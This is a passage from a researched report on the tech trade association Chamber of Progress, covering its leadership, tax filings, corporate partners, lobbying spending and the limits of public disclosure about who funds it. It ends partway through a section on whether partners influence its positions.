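# Chamber of Progress: funding, corporate partners and governance

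## What Chamber of Progress is and who leads it

Chamber of Progress is a US trade association for technology companies. It lobbies Congress and state legislatures, and more recently governments in Europe and Canada, on antitrust, online speech, gig work, self-driving cars, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Its money comes from companies it calls corporate partners, which have included Amazon, Google and Uber. In *Chamber of Progress*, its profile on the legal news site National Law Review, the group calls itself "a center-left tech industry policy coalition" and says its partners have no vote on or veto over its positions.

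The group matters to AI policy mainly because it lobbies on state bills. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The group also defends AI companies in the dispute over training models on copyrighted work, through its Generate & Create campaign. Adam Eisgrau, its senior director for AI, creativity and copyright policy, leads the campaign.

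### Founding and purpose

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, established the group in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021. Democrats had just won the White House and the Senate and already held the House, and many of them wanted tougher rules for large technology companies. According to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition*, Kovacevich promised to work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change. He would also take up the industry's usual concerns, such as competition law and Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Axios found the timing unsurprising, since lobbies tend to follow power. InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by the conservative Capital Research Center, says the group exists to promote the industry's interests to Democratic lawmakers.

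Kovacevich explained his thinking more fully in *Adam Kovacevich*, a 2022 interview with Frost and Lagana for the magazine of the advisory firm Brunswick. He had belonged to several trade associations that were in practice run by their member companies, and he had watched those companies veto one another until the associations could do very little. He also thought that public interest groups on the left had come under pressure to refuse company money and rely solely on foundation grants, which left a gap on the center-left. He told companies to expect to be 70% thrilled with an "effective bulldog" and to tolerate the other 30%. The interview was a sympathetic setting, since one of the interviewers was a former Facebook vice president and Facebook's parent company was then a Chamber of Progress partner. The published version contains no challenge to his account.

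In the same interview, he describes three kinds of Democratic voter. Those he calls "latte liberals" think that technology companies prey on people. He puts them at no more than a third of Democratic voters but believes that they dominate journalism and political staffing. The second kind are contented city and suburban customers of services such as Amazon Prime and Uber, who vote but have no time for council meetings. The third are "dubious dreamers," often Black or Hispanic voters in places like Fresno and the Bronx, who would welcome technology jobs but doubt the promises. Chamber of Progress planned to mobilize the customers and the dreamers as a counterweight to the latte liberals. These are a lobbyist's categories, and the polling he cites in the interview is the group's own.

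### Legal form and public filings

The group is a Virginia nonstock corporation, so it has no shareholders and pays no dividends. It is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the federal tax code, which covers business leagues, nonprofit associations that promote the common interests of a line of business. Chambers of commerce and real estate boards have the same status. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling on the group's exemption dates from August 2021, according to PlainCharity's *CHAMBER OF PROGRESS*, which draws on IRS data.

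A business league differs from a charity mostly in what it may do politically. A charity under section 501(c)(3) may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates, but its donors can deduct their gifts from tax. A business league may spend all its money on lobbying for its industry, and it may take some part in elections as long as they are not its main activity. Companies can't deduct their dues as charitable gifts, but they can usually deduct them as a business expense, except for the share that goes to lobbying and politics.

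A political committee, by contrast, exists to influence elections, and one that registers with the Federal Election Commission must name the people who give it more than $200. Chamber of Progress has no comparable duty to name the companies that pay its dues, but it can give money to political committees. Grantable's *Chamber of Progress* lists $150,000 in grants that the group paid out in 2024, including $50,000 to the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee and $25,000 to the Democratic Governors Association. The other three recipients were the LGBT Technology Institute, the American Constitution Society (a liberal lawyers' network) and NewDEAL, a network of Democratic state and local officials. No Republican organization was on the list, which is about the clearest sign in the records of the group's intended audience.

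The main document the group must make public is Form 990, the return that most tax-exempt organizations file with the IRS every year. It covers income, spending, assets, lobbying, the names of directors and the pay of senior staff. The group's filings are free to read on ProPublica's *Chamber Of Progress*, a page in its database of nonprofit returns. For 2020 the group filed the shorter Form 990-EZ, which is for organizations with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets. The full returns begin with 2021. They are always somewhat old when they appear, because a group that reports by calendar year can, with an extension, file as late as mid-November of the following year. The most recent figures on ProPublica are for 2024.

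Several websites copy this data, and the copies contain mistakes. Grantable, for example, attributes its figures to Form 990-PF, the return for private foundations. The numbers match ProPublica's, but the original filing is a safer source for details.

Two other ways to get the group's records are less well known. Federal law entitles the public to see an organization's application for tax exemption, which normally includes its founding documents. The group also stated on its 2022 return that it provides its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements on request. Siviq, a site that republishes tax data, reproduces that statement along with most of the return. The bylaws are probably the most useful document to request, since they should set out how directors get their seats. The group also files quarterly reports on its federal lobbying, and its lobbyists appear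 in state registers.

### Adam Kovacevich

Kovacevich began his career in Democratic politics. He was a spokesman for Cal Dooley, a California congressman who co-founded the moderate New Democrat Coalition, and later worked for Senator Joe Lieberman, both in the Senate and on Lieberman's 2004 presidential campaign. In 2007 he joined Google, where he rose to lead the 15-person team for US policy strategy and external affairs. In that job, according to Frost and Lagana, he ran the company's US public policy campaigns.

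He left Google in 2019, while the company was overhauling its lobbying operation. According to the Revolving Door Project's *Silicon Valley’s Not-So Subtle Influence Peddler Wants Attention* (2024), Google pushed him out. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government, and the article is openly hostile to him. He then headed government relations for North America and Asia Pacific at Lime, the scooter-rental company, until he turned to Chamber of Progress. *About Adam*, on his own website, describes him as a "veteran Democratic tech industry leader." That fairly describes his employment, but his personal politics have been more mixed. While at Google he gave money to candidates of both parties, and he has supported campaigns of Tom Cotton, the Republican senator from Arkansas and a friend from Harvard.

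He still appears to run the group. The 2024 return lists him as chief executive, and in July 2026 he was its contact for federal lobbying.

His pay is on every full return. The figures below come from ProPublica. "Other compensation" means retirement contributions and untaxed benefits.

| Year | Reported pay | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $369,935 | $16,504 | $386,439 |
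| 2022 | $455,593 | $18,609 | $474,202 |
| 2023 | $472,780 | $33,508 | $506,288 |
| 2024 | $524,064 | $20,939 | $545,003 |

Reported pay rose by about 42% in three years. The 2022 figure was all base salary, according to the return data on Siviq. Organizations must state on Form 990 whether independent people reviewed and approved the chief executive's pay, using comparisons with similar jobs and keeping a record of the decision. The group answered no for 2022. The tax code does not require that procedure, and an organization must answer no if it skipped any part of it. Still, the return does not show that anyone independent of Kovacevich set his salary.

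### Staff and offices

The group had five employees in October 2021 and reported 18 for 2022, according to Siviq. The staff on a given day in 2022 was probably smaller than 18, because Form 990 counts everyone who was on the payroll at any point in the year, including part-timers and people who left. Every full return lists this count on its first page. Executive pay and other wages together rose from $1.63 million in 2022 to $2.51 million in 2023 and $2.61 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. Some of that increase must be raises, but the jump in 2023 looks like hiring.

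The 2024 return lists eight employees besides Kovacevich. Timothy O'Boyle, vice president of tech policy, was the best paid of them at $225,752. Kaitlyn Harger was the senior economist, and Vidushi Dyall ran legal analysis. Mark Jenssen directed campaigns, and Kirsten D'Souza handled alliances with other organizations. Robert Singleton covered the western states, and Kouri Marshall handled state and local government affairs. Turnover seems to be high, since none of the four employees listed with Kovacevich for 2022 appears on the 2024 list, though the form covers only the better-paid staff.

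The eighth, Brett Fleming, manages relations with the companies that fund Chamber of Progress. His staff biography, Chamber of Progress' *Brett Fleming*, shows that he came from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, where he sought corporate support for its technology programs. Before that he worked at the US Chamber of Commerce.

State lobbyists often earn too little to be listed on the group's tax return, but they appear in state lobbying registers. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Chamber of Progress*, an entry in Washington State's register, gives the background of Alain Xiong-Calmes, then the group's Northeast director. He had been a deputy secretary under Tom Wolf, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, and had worked for Bob Casey, a Democratic senator. Hiring people whom Democratic officials already know fits the group's stated aim. By October 2024 Brianna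 January had the Northeast post, according to VPAP's *Chamber of Progress*, a page where the Virginia Public Access Project republishes state lobbying records.

The headquarters are in McLean, Virginia, a suburb of Washington. The group spent $27,709 on premises in 2022, which is very little for 18 people, so most staff probably worked from home or in their own regions.

The group established itself in the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2024, according to Osman (2025) in *Tech lobby group Chamber of Progress expands to Canada*. Its senior director for Europe is Kayvan Hazemi-Jebelli. Informa Connect's conference program, *Kayvan Hazemi-Jebelli*, still listed him in that role for a London event on June 30, 2026. He spent a decade as a competition lawyer, part of it in the European Commission department that enforces EU antitrust law, according to *Kayvan Hazemi-Jebelli*, his author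 page at CEPA, a Washington think tank.

A Canadian operation followed in October 2025, led by Josh Tabish, a former policy director at the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, which manages the .ca domain. Osman reported that Tabish warned in his first blog post that Canada's push for digital sovereignty could slide into protectionism. Tabish also urged the government to rethink the approach behind the Online News Act, which makes the largest platforms pay news publishers. Google, a founding partner of the group, is subject to that law.

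### The advisory board

Chamber of Progress also has an advisory board, whose members advise the group and add to its standing but do not govern it. In 2021 the group listed 13 members, including three serving Democratic state legislators, Senator Jeff Bridges of Colorado, Senator Troy Singleton of New Jersey and Assemblymember Blanca Rubio of California. The others were Vikrum Aiyer, Roy Bahat, Hillary Brill, Maura Corbett, Malcom Glenn, Michele Jawando, Helen Milby, Joefass Miller, Alejandro Roark and Julie Samuels.

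The list overlaps with the board of directors, which has legal authority over the organization. Corbett and Samuels were directors from the start, and Brill was one by 2022.

The legislators are the more delicate case, because the trade group lobbies statehouses and had advisers who vote in them. Whether this created a conflict of interest would depend on which bills came before the legislators while they were advisers and whether the group paid them, and a list of names doesn't show either. Any payments should be looked for in the legislators' financial disclosures. Form 990 does not require a list of advisers, so readers have to check the group's website for current advisers and archived copies of the site for past ones.

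## How to find out which companies fund it

Chamber of Progress publishes the names of its corporate partners but not what each one pays. The best evidence of who funds it is the group's own partner list, together with the statements some companies publish about the organizations they support. A company that appears in both is almost certainly a funder. Lobbying registers are backed by law but rarely list the companies that fund a trade group. Encyclopedias and nonprofit-data sites can provide leads, but some of what they publish about this group is incomplete or wrong.

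### The group's own partner list

When the group launched in March 2021, Axios listed 13 partner companies. CPI, a competition-law news service, repeated a shorter list from The Hill that included Grubhub, which Axios had not mentioned. By the end of 2021, the group appears to have added Apple, Lyft, Nuro, StubHub and Turo to its partner page.

| Main business | Launch partners, March 2021 | Apparently added by the end of 2021 |
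|---|---|---|
| Large platforms | Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, Twitter (now X) | Apple |
| Gig work and delivery | DoorDash, Grubhub, Instacart, Uber, Wing | Lyft |
| Self-driving vehicles | Waymo | Nuro |
| Other | Automattic, Getaround, Lime, Zillow | StubHub, Turo |

Alphabet owns Google, Waymo and the drone delivery company Wing, so three of the 14 launch partners had the same owner. Counting names therefore makes the funding look more widely spread than it was. The list doesn't show whether Alphabet's companies pay separately.

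The launch partners included no finance, cryptocurrency or specialist AI companies, although Amazon, Facebook and Google were all building AI systems. The group has since taken positions on both AI and digital assets. Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources*, an index of its publications, lists a March 2024 comment urging a federal agency to allow both open and closed AI models. In May 2024 the group published a paper supporting a House bill on digital assets. Companies from those industries may well have joined by then, but these positions aren't evidence that any of them paid the group.

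The current list of corporate partners should be on the Partners page, linked from the main menu of the group's website. The names in the table date from 2021, and the membership has probably changed since.

A saved copy of the Partners page shows which companies the group acknowledged as partners on the day it was saved. A listing is also good evidence that a company paid, since Kovacevich said at the launch that the partner companies were contributing money. It doesn't prove how much the company paid, when it started or whether it paid in a particular year.

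It is harder to tell when a company has left, since it can stop paying without announcing it. The practical method is to compare archived copies of the Partners page, for example in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. If a name appears in one copy but not the next, the company probably left between those two dates. A company's absence from a news story is very weak evidence that it isn't a partner, because reporters usually mention only the best-known ones.

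### What the companies disclose

Google publishes a yearly list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, of the politically active organizations it supports. The 2025 list includes Chamber of Progress. This is stronger evidence than the launch announcement because it comes from the funder and is much more recent.

The list also gives no amounts. It covers the groups that receive the "most substantial" contributions from Google's US government affairs and public policy team, but "substantial" is a loose term, since the list includes more than 300 organizations, from the US Chamber of Commerce to the Rotary Club of San Bruno. It could omit money from Waymo, Wing or another part of Google.

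According to Google's *Transparency* page, last updated in February 2026, the company forbids trade associations from using its dues for political expenditures. It states this in a letter with every payment and reserves the right to stop paying any organization that breaks the rule. If Google counts Chamber of Progress's 2024 gifts to Democratic campaign organizations as political expenditures, the group should have paid for them with other companies' money. Outsiders can't check this because the public tax return doesn't show which partner's money funded a gift.

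Amazon, Apple, Meta, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash are all listed on US stock exchanges, and large listed companies often publish political spending statements for their shareholders. Readers can look for a list of trade associations on each company's investor relations or public policy pages. These statements are largely voluntary, and companies choose their own reporting thresholds, so a company that doesn't list Chamber of Progress may only have paid it too little to report. The evidence that these six companies fund the group is still its own list and press reports, neither of which gives a dollar figure.

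A company's own disclosures can reveal funding that other sources omit. In November 2026, a popular online encyclopedia's article on Chamber of Progress named Amazon, Apple, Meta, Uber, Zillow and several smaller companies as funders. It didn't name Google, though it included Google's sister companies Waymo and Wing and cited a 2021 CNBC headline that called Google a funder. The article introduced the names with "such as," so it didn't claim to be complete, but a reader who assumed it was would conclude that Google had stopped paying. Google's 2025 list contradicts that conclusion.

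### Federal lobbying filings

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists to register and report their clients, the issues they work on and the money involved. It does not require a trade group to name everyone who pays its dues. The person or firm that registers has to name a company behind the client only if the company meets both of these conditions:

- It contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to fund the lobbying.
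- It actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling the lobbying.

A partner that pays its dues and leaves the lobbying to the group's staff doesn't meet the second condition, however much it pays.

The registrant may also leave out a company that takes an active part if the client's website already lists that company as a member or contributor, but the registration must then give the address of the web page. The registrant must still name any company that plans, supervises or controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part."

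A Chamber of Progress registration that lists no partner companies therefore proves little. The partners might have no part in the lobbying, or some might be actively involved but already named on the Partners page. A web address in the affiliated organizations section would be more informative, since it would suggest that the registrant was relying on the exception.

Chamber of Progress files lobbying disclosures for its own lobbyists, and the outside firms it hires file separately. The U.S. Senate database lists it as a client of Corcoran Street Group, a Washington lobbying firm, from March 2024. The client record describes Chamber of Progress as an "interest group" and names no funders, so checking for them requires opening the firm's full registration and any later amendments.

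### State registers

Most of the available state records on the group identify its lobbyists rather than its funders. Its Virginia registration, republished by the Virginia Public Access Project, gives a lobbyist's name and a subject broad enough to cover almost anything the group does, "issues and matters regarding technological innovation." The Washington Public Disclosure Commission requires employers of lobbyists to file a report for every year they have a lobbyist registered, even if they have nothing to report. These filings help track where the group is active, but they don't identify the companies that fund it.

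New York goes further by requiring some organizations that lobby on their own behalf to name each source that gave more than $2,500 toward the lobbying. The rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists*, applies to those that spend more than $15,000 on lobbying in a year and devote at least 3% of their total spending to lobbying in New York. A parallel section, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, applies the same rule to clients that hire outside lobbyists.

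The 3% test could easily exclude Chamber of Progress. The nonprofit-data site Impala puts the group's 2024 budget at around $8 million, and 3% of that is $240,000. The group has tried to influence policy in New York, for instance by writing to the New York City mayor's office about short-term rentals in December 2022. But such a letter costs very little, and the group might be active there for years without reaching the threshold.

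Even above the threshold, the amounts could stay private, because New York exempts an organization from reporting how much a source gave if the money was membership dues. The legislature added this exemption in a bill at the end of the 2016 session, according to New York Focus' *Business Group Fighting Tax Hikes Shields Information About Funders* (2026). David Grandeau, formerly the state's top lobbying regulator, told the outlet that becoming a dues-paying member is "one way to avoid the source of funding." However, the law exempts only the amounts, not the names of the sources.

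Chamber of Progress records nearly all its income as partnership dues, so it would probably claim the exemption, but it may not qualify. The exemption covers dues that enable a company to be "a member of the reporting entity," and the group calls the companies that pay it partners and gives them no vote. New York's ethics commission would have to decide whether these partners count as members. Any New York filing may not stay available for long, because the law requires the commission to keep these reports for only three years.

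### The EU Transparency Register

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organizations that try to influence EU policy. It is meant to show whose interests they represent and what resources they use, including donations. Chamber of Progress does the kind of work the register covers. Its senior director for Europe argued in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chamber of Progress responded* that the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, would regulate areas that existing rules already cover.

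Registration is voluntary in principle, according to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*. However, members of the European Commission and their private offices may meet only registered lobbyists. The lack of an entry for the group doesn't prove it has broken a rule, but would be hard to reconcile with a record of meetings with commissioners.

An entry might not show who funds the group either, because what an organization must report about its finances depends on the interests it represents. Trade associations generally estimate their yearly lobbying costs, while nonprofits with no commercial interests must report their main sources of funding. An entry for Chamber of Progress would therefore be more likely to show what it spends in Brussels than what Amazon or Google pays it. The organization supplies the information itself, and the register's staff check its quality. Old declarations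 remain on the EU's open data portal, so readers can check whether the group has changed its answers.

### The Advanced Technology Alliance grant

Some money may reach Chamber of Progress through other nonprofits. Impala's page about the group lists one funder, the Advanced Technology Alliance of Sausalito, California, with "total funding" of $1.6 million and a funding share of 3%. The page also lists the largest grant the group received in 2023, at just over $45,000. An AI-written summary at the top attributes the $1.6 million to "an undisclosed source," although the page names the Alliance further down.

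The $1.6 million is almost certainly the Alliance's total giving. Impala reports on its page about the Alliance that it gave about that much to all its recipients combined in 2023. Three percent of $1.6 million is $48,000, which fits the smaller figure. Someone seems to have put the Alliance's total in the column for a single recipient.

Two other sites rule out the larger figure. Cause IQ's *Advanced Technology Alliance* lists the Alliance's largest grant in 2023 as $300,000 to Protect App-Based Drivers and Services. That coalition was behind Proposition 22, the 2020 California ballot measure that let app companies keep treating drivers as independent contractors. Grantable's *Advanced Technology Alliance* lists a total of $130,000 in recorded grants from the Alliance to Virginia organizations. Chamber of Progress is in Virginia, so it can't have received more than that, and probably received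 less, since the recipients seem to be spread over several Virginia cities.

A grant of about $45,000 is plausible but unconfirmed. The Alliance's 2022 return, reproduced by Siviq, lists nine grants, none of them to Chamber of Progress. The 2023 return should show whether the grant was made, because Schedule I of Form 990 lists each US organization that received more than $5,000. Neither of Impala's figures belongs in an account of Chamber of Progress's funding until someone finds its name there.

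Even a confirmed grant would not show where the money originally came from. The Alliance is a 501(c)(4) organization, a type of nonprofit that can lobby and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. The public copy of its 2022 tax return has the word "restricted" in place of every contributor's name and amount.

Some evidence suggests a connection to the gig industry. Cause IQ found a $100,000 grant to the Alliance from the Massachusetts Coalition for Independent Work. The Alliance's president is Jordan Markwith, and The Markup's *Uber and Lyft Donated to Community Groups* (2021) identified a person of that name as Lyft's head of external affairs. This doesn't prove that Lyft paid for any particular grant.

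### Named projects

Chamber of Progress also works under project names, such as Generate & Create and the State AI Leadership Project. A project can have its own sponsors, so the group's partner list is not enough to show who pays for it. The project's website may list its sponsors and the legal name of the organization that runs it. If that organization is a separate nonprofit, it has its own tax returns. If it is Chamber of Progress, the project's money is part of the group's totals, and the public can't tell which partners paid for the work unless the group names the sponsors.

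## How much money it receives, where it goes and what stays undisclosed

Chamber of Progress took in about $59 million from its founding through 2024, about half of it in 2022. Its tax returns show the totals but not what any company paid, and they describe the largest expenses only in general terms.

### Income and reserves

The first page of Form 990 lists total revenue on line 12, total expenses on line 18, and net assets, meaning what the group owns minus what it owes, on line 22. The figures below come from ProPublica, which also links to the returns.

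| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.15 million | $0 | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| 2021 | $10.61 million | $6.16 million | $4.45 million | $4.60 million |
| 2022 | $29.92 million | $24.24 million | $5.68 million | $10.27 million |
| 2023 | $8.68 million | $6.53 million | $2.15 million | $12.42 million |
| 2024 | $9.68 million | $8.17 million | $1.51 million | $14.04 million |

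The 2025 return was not on the data sites by mid-2026. Anyone can request it from the group before the IRS publishes it, because the group must by law provide copies of its three latest returns.

Revenue nearly tripled in 2022, fell by 71% in 2023 and rose by 12% in 2024. Excluding 2022 and the few weeks of 2020, the group has taken in between $8.7 million and $10.6 million a year. It has run a surplus every year, and its reserve at the end of 2024 would have covered about 1.7 years of spending at that year's rate. By then it had also begun to earn investment income, which came to $156,448 in 2024.

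Annual revenue is only a rough guide to when companies paid. The group uses accrual accounting, so it records revenue when it is earned, which may be before the money arrives. At the end of 2021 it was still waiting for $3.5 million, about a third of that year's revenue, according to the return data on Siviq. A year later the figure was $525,000, so some of the 2021 revenue probably arrived in 2022.

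### Where the 2022 money went

Nearly all the 2022 revenue, $29.7 million, was partnership dues. The only other item was $183,000 described as a returned check from a vendor, which is probably a refund rather than new income.

The group spent $24.2 million that year, including $20.2 million on five contractors. Form 990 lists only the five highest-paid contractors that received more than $100,000, but the group reported no others above that amount.

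| Contractor | Service, as described on the return | Paid in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Penta Group Holdings | Public affairs consulting | $10,860,301 |
| Beekeeper Group | Communications, advocacy and digital work | $6,798,299 |
| Path to Victory | Strategic communication | $1,753,954 |
| Normington Petts & Associates | Polling and research | $666,280 |
| Black Rock Group | Advertising and marketing consulting | $167,189 |

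These contracts were also very large for the firms. According to Siviq's *Beekeeper Group LLC*, nine nonprofits have reported paying Beekeeper a total of $9.5 million over several years. Chamber of Progress's 2022 payments alone make up 72% of that.

The group reported $20.4 million in "project expenses," close to the total for the five contractors. It also reported $393,408 for advertising and $255,000 for outside lobbyists. Business leagues don't have to divide their spending by program, and the group left the columns for that blank, so the return doesn't show how much it spent on antitrust, gig work or any other issue.

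Staff pay made up about 7% of spending in 2022 and 32% in 2024, so most of the drop in spending after 2022 was in outside work. The contractor tables in the 2023 and 2024 returns should show which of the five firms stayed on.

### The campaign against the 2022 antitrust bill

The obvious explanation for the surge is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the largest technology companies from favoring their own services in anticompetitive ways. For example, Google could not have placed its own reviews above those of other sites in search results, according to Axios' *Antitrust bill's progress sparks tech lobbying splurge* (2022). Amazon could not have favored its own-label products over other sellers' products. Both companies were partners of the group.

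The best estimate of the group's part in the campaign comes from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising. Walsh (2022), in *Internet Regulation*, an analysis for the firm, counted $43.8 million in new advertising against the bill. The ads began on May 26, 2022, and were due to run until at least July 11. These were the largest buyers:

| Advertiser | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Computer and Communications Industry Association | More than $22 million |
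| Taxpayers Protection Alliance | $11 million |
| Chamber of Progress | $4 million |
| New Democracy | $2.5 million |
| Consumer Technology Association | $2.4 million |
| NetChoice | $0.9 million |

The estimated $4 million is about ten times what the group reported spending on advertising in 2022. If the estimate is roughly right, the group must have recorded most of the cost under another heading, and only "project expenses" is large enough to include it. The payments to the contractors may therefore cover airtime they bought for the group as well as their own fees.

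Broadcasters' records confirm the group was buying ads at the time. TV stations must keep public files on ads about national political issues, and the Federal Communications Commission's *Political Files* database includes the group's orders with a Phoenix station in June 2022. It also includes an order with a Reno station and invoices for June and July from another station.

Cox Media's *Contract Data Report* (2022) shows that Chamber of Progress booked a 30-second ad called "Solve Real Problems" on CNN and MSNBC in Tucson, to start on June 20. Three days before the start, a revision cut the order to zero spots and $0. Because orders can be cancelled like this, invoices are better evidence of spending. The media buyer, 1060 Advisors, isn't among the five contractors on the group's tax return. It may have worked for one of them, or the group may have paid it $100,000 or less, too little to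 require listing.

The group seems to have spent very little on social media. According to a news report reposted by NetChoice, another technology trade group, Chamber of Progress spent around $18,000 on Facebook ads about the antitrust bills. Kovacevich told the reporter that the ads would "educate voters about how the bill would impact them" and draw attention to Democrats who had raised concerns.

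Much larger figures circulated that year, but they cover the whole industry. In September, *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress’ most aggressive oversight* (Edgerton and Birnbaum, 2022) reported the industry's total. Two months later, the Tech Oversight Project, which was campaigning for the bill, said in *Google, Apple Rivals to Launch Ad Campaign for Bill Against Big Tech* (2022) that groups "such as" Chamber of Progress had spent over $120 million on television ads. Chamber of Progress spent $30.4 million in total in 2021 and 2022, so most of that $120 million must have come from others.

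In *ICYMI*, a press release from November 10, 2022, the Tech Oversight Project also said Kovacevich had "openly threatened" to run ads against Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, over antitrust. Five days later, it said more mildly that Politico's story about a memo by Kovacevich had "hinted" that Warnock should be wary. Neither statement shows that Chamber of Progress bought such ads.

The timing fits the theory that partners paid extra for this fight. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023, and the group's revenue then dropped by 71%. However, nothing in the records ties the contractors' $20.2 million to the bill. If AdImpact's estimate is right and all of that spending went through the contractors, about $16 million remains unexplained. Some of it could have paid for bill-related work that AdImpact didn't track, such as polling, digital campaigns or television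 ads later in the year. It could also have paid for something else.

Adding up the station invoices is probably the best way to narrow the gap. The total would be a minimum for the group's broadcast spending, though stations have to keep these files for only two years, so some may already be gone.

### Grants

Grants made up less than 2% of the group's spending in 2024. It gave $16,000 in 2021, $101,017 in 2022, $110,000 in 2023 and $150,000 in 2024.

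The largest recipient since 2022 has been the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to state legislatures. It received $10,000 in 2022, $55,000 in 2023 and $50,000 in 2024. The Democratic Governors Association received $30,000 in 2023 and slightly less in 2024.

The stated purposes suggest the group was paying for access as well as supporting a cause. GrantExec, a grant-search site, lists the 2023 payment to the legislative committee as a "Speakers Council membership" and the payment to the governors as a membership. Such memberships usually give donors a chance to meet officeholders. The group also gave $10,000 in each of 2022 and 2023 to the foundation of the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures.

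Most of the 2022 grant money has no named recipient. Intellispect, another site that reproduces the return, lists two grants of $10,000 each, which leaves $81,017. The rest presumably went to at least 17 recipients in grants of $5,000 or less, which the form doesn't itemize. The return also mislabels the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, a political organization, as a 501(c)(3) charity.

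Political organizations like these two Democratic groups must report their donors to the IRS, often several times a year. Readers can therefore find Chamber of Progress's recent political gifts sooner in those reports than in its next tax return.

### What Schedule C says about lobbying

On its 2022 return, the group reported all $24,240,229 of its expenses as nondeductible lobbying and political costs. The figure comes from a tax calculation that gives associations a reason to estimate high, so it does not prove that the group spent every dollar on lobbying.

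Companies can't deduct the share of their trade association dues that pays for lobbying and politics, so the association has to estimate that share and notify its members. If the estimate it gives them is too low, it generally owes a 21% "proxy tax" on the shortfall, unless it gets permission to add the shortfall to the next year's notices. The calculation is in Part III of Schedule C, which the IRS says applies to business leagues, unions and social welfare groups that receive dues and are subject to these rules.

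Part III begins by asking whether members couldn't have deducted substantially all of their dues anyway, for instance because the members are themselves tax-exempt. The group answered no, as one would expect when its partners are companies. It then had to complete the following lines:

| Line | 2022 amount |
|---|---|
| Dues from members | $29,312,121 |
| Lobbying and political spending this year | $24,240,229 |
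| Carryover from last year | −$3,621,291 |
| Total lobbying and political spending | $20,618,938 |
| Dues the group told partners they couldn't deduct | $29,312,121 |
| Amount subject to proxy tax | −$8,693,183 |

The last line is total lobbying and political spending minus the dues covered by the notices. It is negative, so the group owed no proxy tax.

The group probably also treated all its 2021 dues as nondeductible and all its 2021 expenses as lobbying and political costs. It had $9,785,320 in program revenue and $6,164,029 in expenses that year. The difference, $3,621,291, exactly matches the negative carryover, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

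The $24.2 million is probably a poor measure of lobbying. The notices covered $5.1 million more in dues than the group's total spending in 2022, and unspent money can't have paid for lobbying. The $24.2 million also includes insurance, accounting fees and $7,182 of depreciation. The tax rules count a share of overhead as lobbying, but the group also described a legal advocacy program, and court briefs generally fall outside the rules' definition of lobbying.

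Classifying everything as lobbying spares the group's staff from tracking their time in detail and removes the risk of a 21% tax. However, the partners lose a deduction they might have been partly entitled to.

The $255,000 in fees to outside lobbyists covers only part of the group's lobbying. It leaves out lobbying by the group's own staff and wouldn't normally include ads urging the public to oppose a bill, which count as lobbying under the tax rules. The group's total lobbying spending for 2022 was somewhere between $255,000 and $24.2 million, and the size of the contractor payments suggests that it was well into the millions.

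Federal lobbying reports won't settle the question either. On the form in the U.S. Senate database, organizations that report their own lobbying expenses can choose either the lobbying law's definition of lobbying or the tax code's. The lobbying law's definition leaves out state lobbying and most advertising to the public, so a group can report a small amount to the Senate and a very large one to the IRS without contradicting itself.

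"Lobbying and political" is a single category, but on its 2022 return the group answered no to a question about whether it had taken part in political campaigns for or against candidates. By its own account, the total therefore included no such activity.

### Why the returns name no payers

Schedule B, the part of Form 990 that lists large contributors, generally covers anyone who gave $5,000 or more in a year. It applies only to contributions. Dues that buy benefits of similar value count as program revenue, like fees for a service, and trade associations commonly record dues this way. Chamber of Progress reported zero contributions in 2022, put all its dues under program revenue, and answered that it didn't have to file Schedule B.

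Even a completed Schedule B would not show the public who paid, because the public copy of a business league's return omits contributors' names and addresses. Since 2020, business leagues have not had to give those names to the IRS, although they must still keep a record of them. The group does not voluntarily publish its partners' payments.

A Schedule B that withholds funders' names can still show how far an organization relies on its biggest funders, because it lists the size of each contribution. The US Chamber of Commerce, a much larger and unrelated business group, reported about $197 million in contributions on its 2021 return. According to Public Citizen's *The Interests of the Few*, the return itemized 1,308 of them, averaging about $146,000. For Chamber of Progress in 2022, however, readers can't tell whether one company paid most of the $29.7 million or many companies shared it.

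The exception is 2021, when the group recorded $825,000 as contributions, about 8% of its revenue. At least one contributor almost certainly gave $5,000 or more, so the full return for that year should include a Schedule B with individual amounts. Of the group's own filings, that schedule is the most likely to show the size of a single payment, but it would not cover the other $9.8 million, which was program revenue.

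## How to test the claim that partners have no vote

Public records support the claim only in a narrow sense. According to the group's 2022 tax return, no company could appoint a director or approve a governance decision. But the return doesn't show who decides the group's policy positions, and where outsiders can compare those positions with the partners' interests, most of them match.

### What the group claims

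Chamber of Progress says in its National Law Review profile, "Our corporate partners do not have a vote on or veto over our positions." It also says that it doesn't speak for individual partners and that it stays true to its principles "even when our partners disagree."

The 2022 return, reproduced by Siviq, has almost the same wording. Partners "do not have a vote on or veto power over these positions," although they support the group's work "overall."

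In February 2026, Chamber of Progress repeated the claim that its partners have no vote. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre had invited it to respond after Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, criticized technology companies' lobbying on social media rules. Hazemi-Jebelli, Chamber of Progress's senior director for Europe, made the claim in the same words as the profile.

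At its launch in 2021, the group went further and said that no partner would have a seat on its board, according to CPI. The Washington Times (2021) reported that partners would also have no "decision-making authority" over its policies.

None of these statements rules out a partner suggesting topics, commenting on drafts or paying extra for a campaign. It helps to ask three separate questions:

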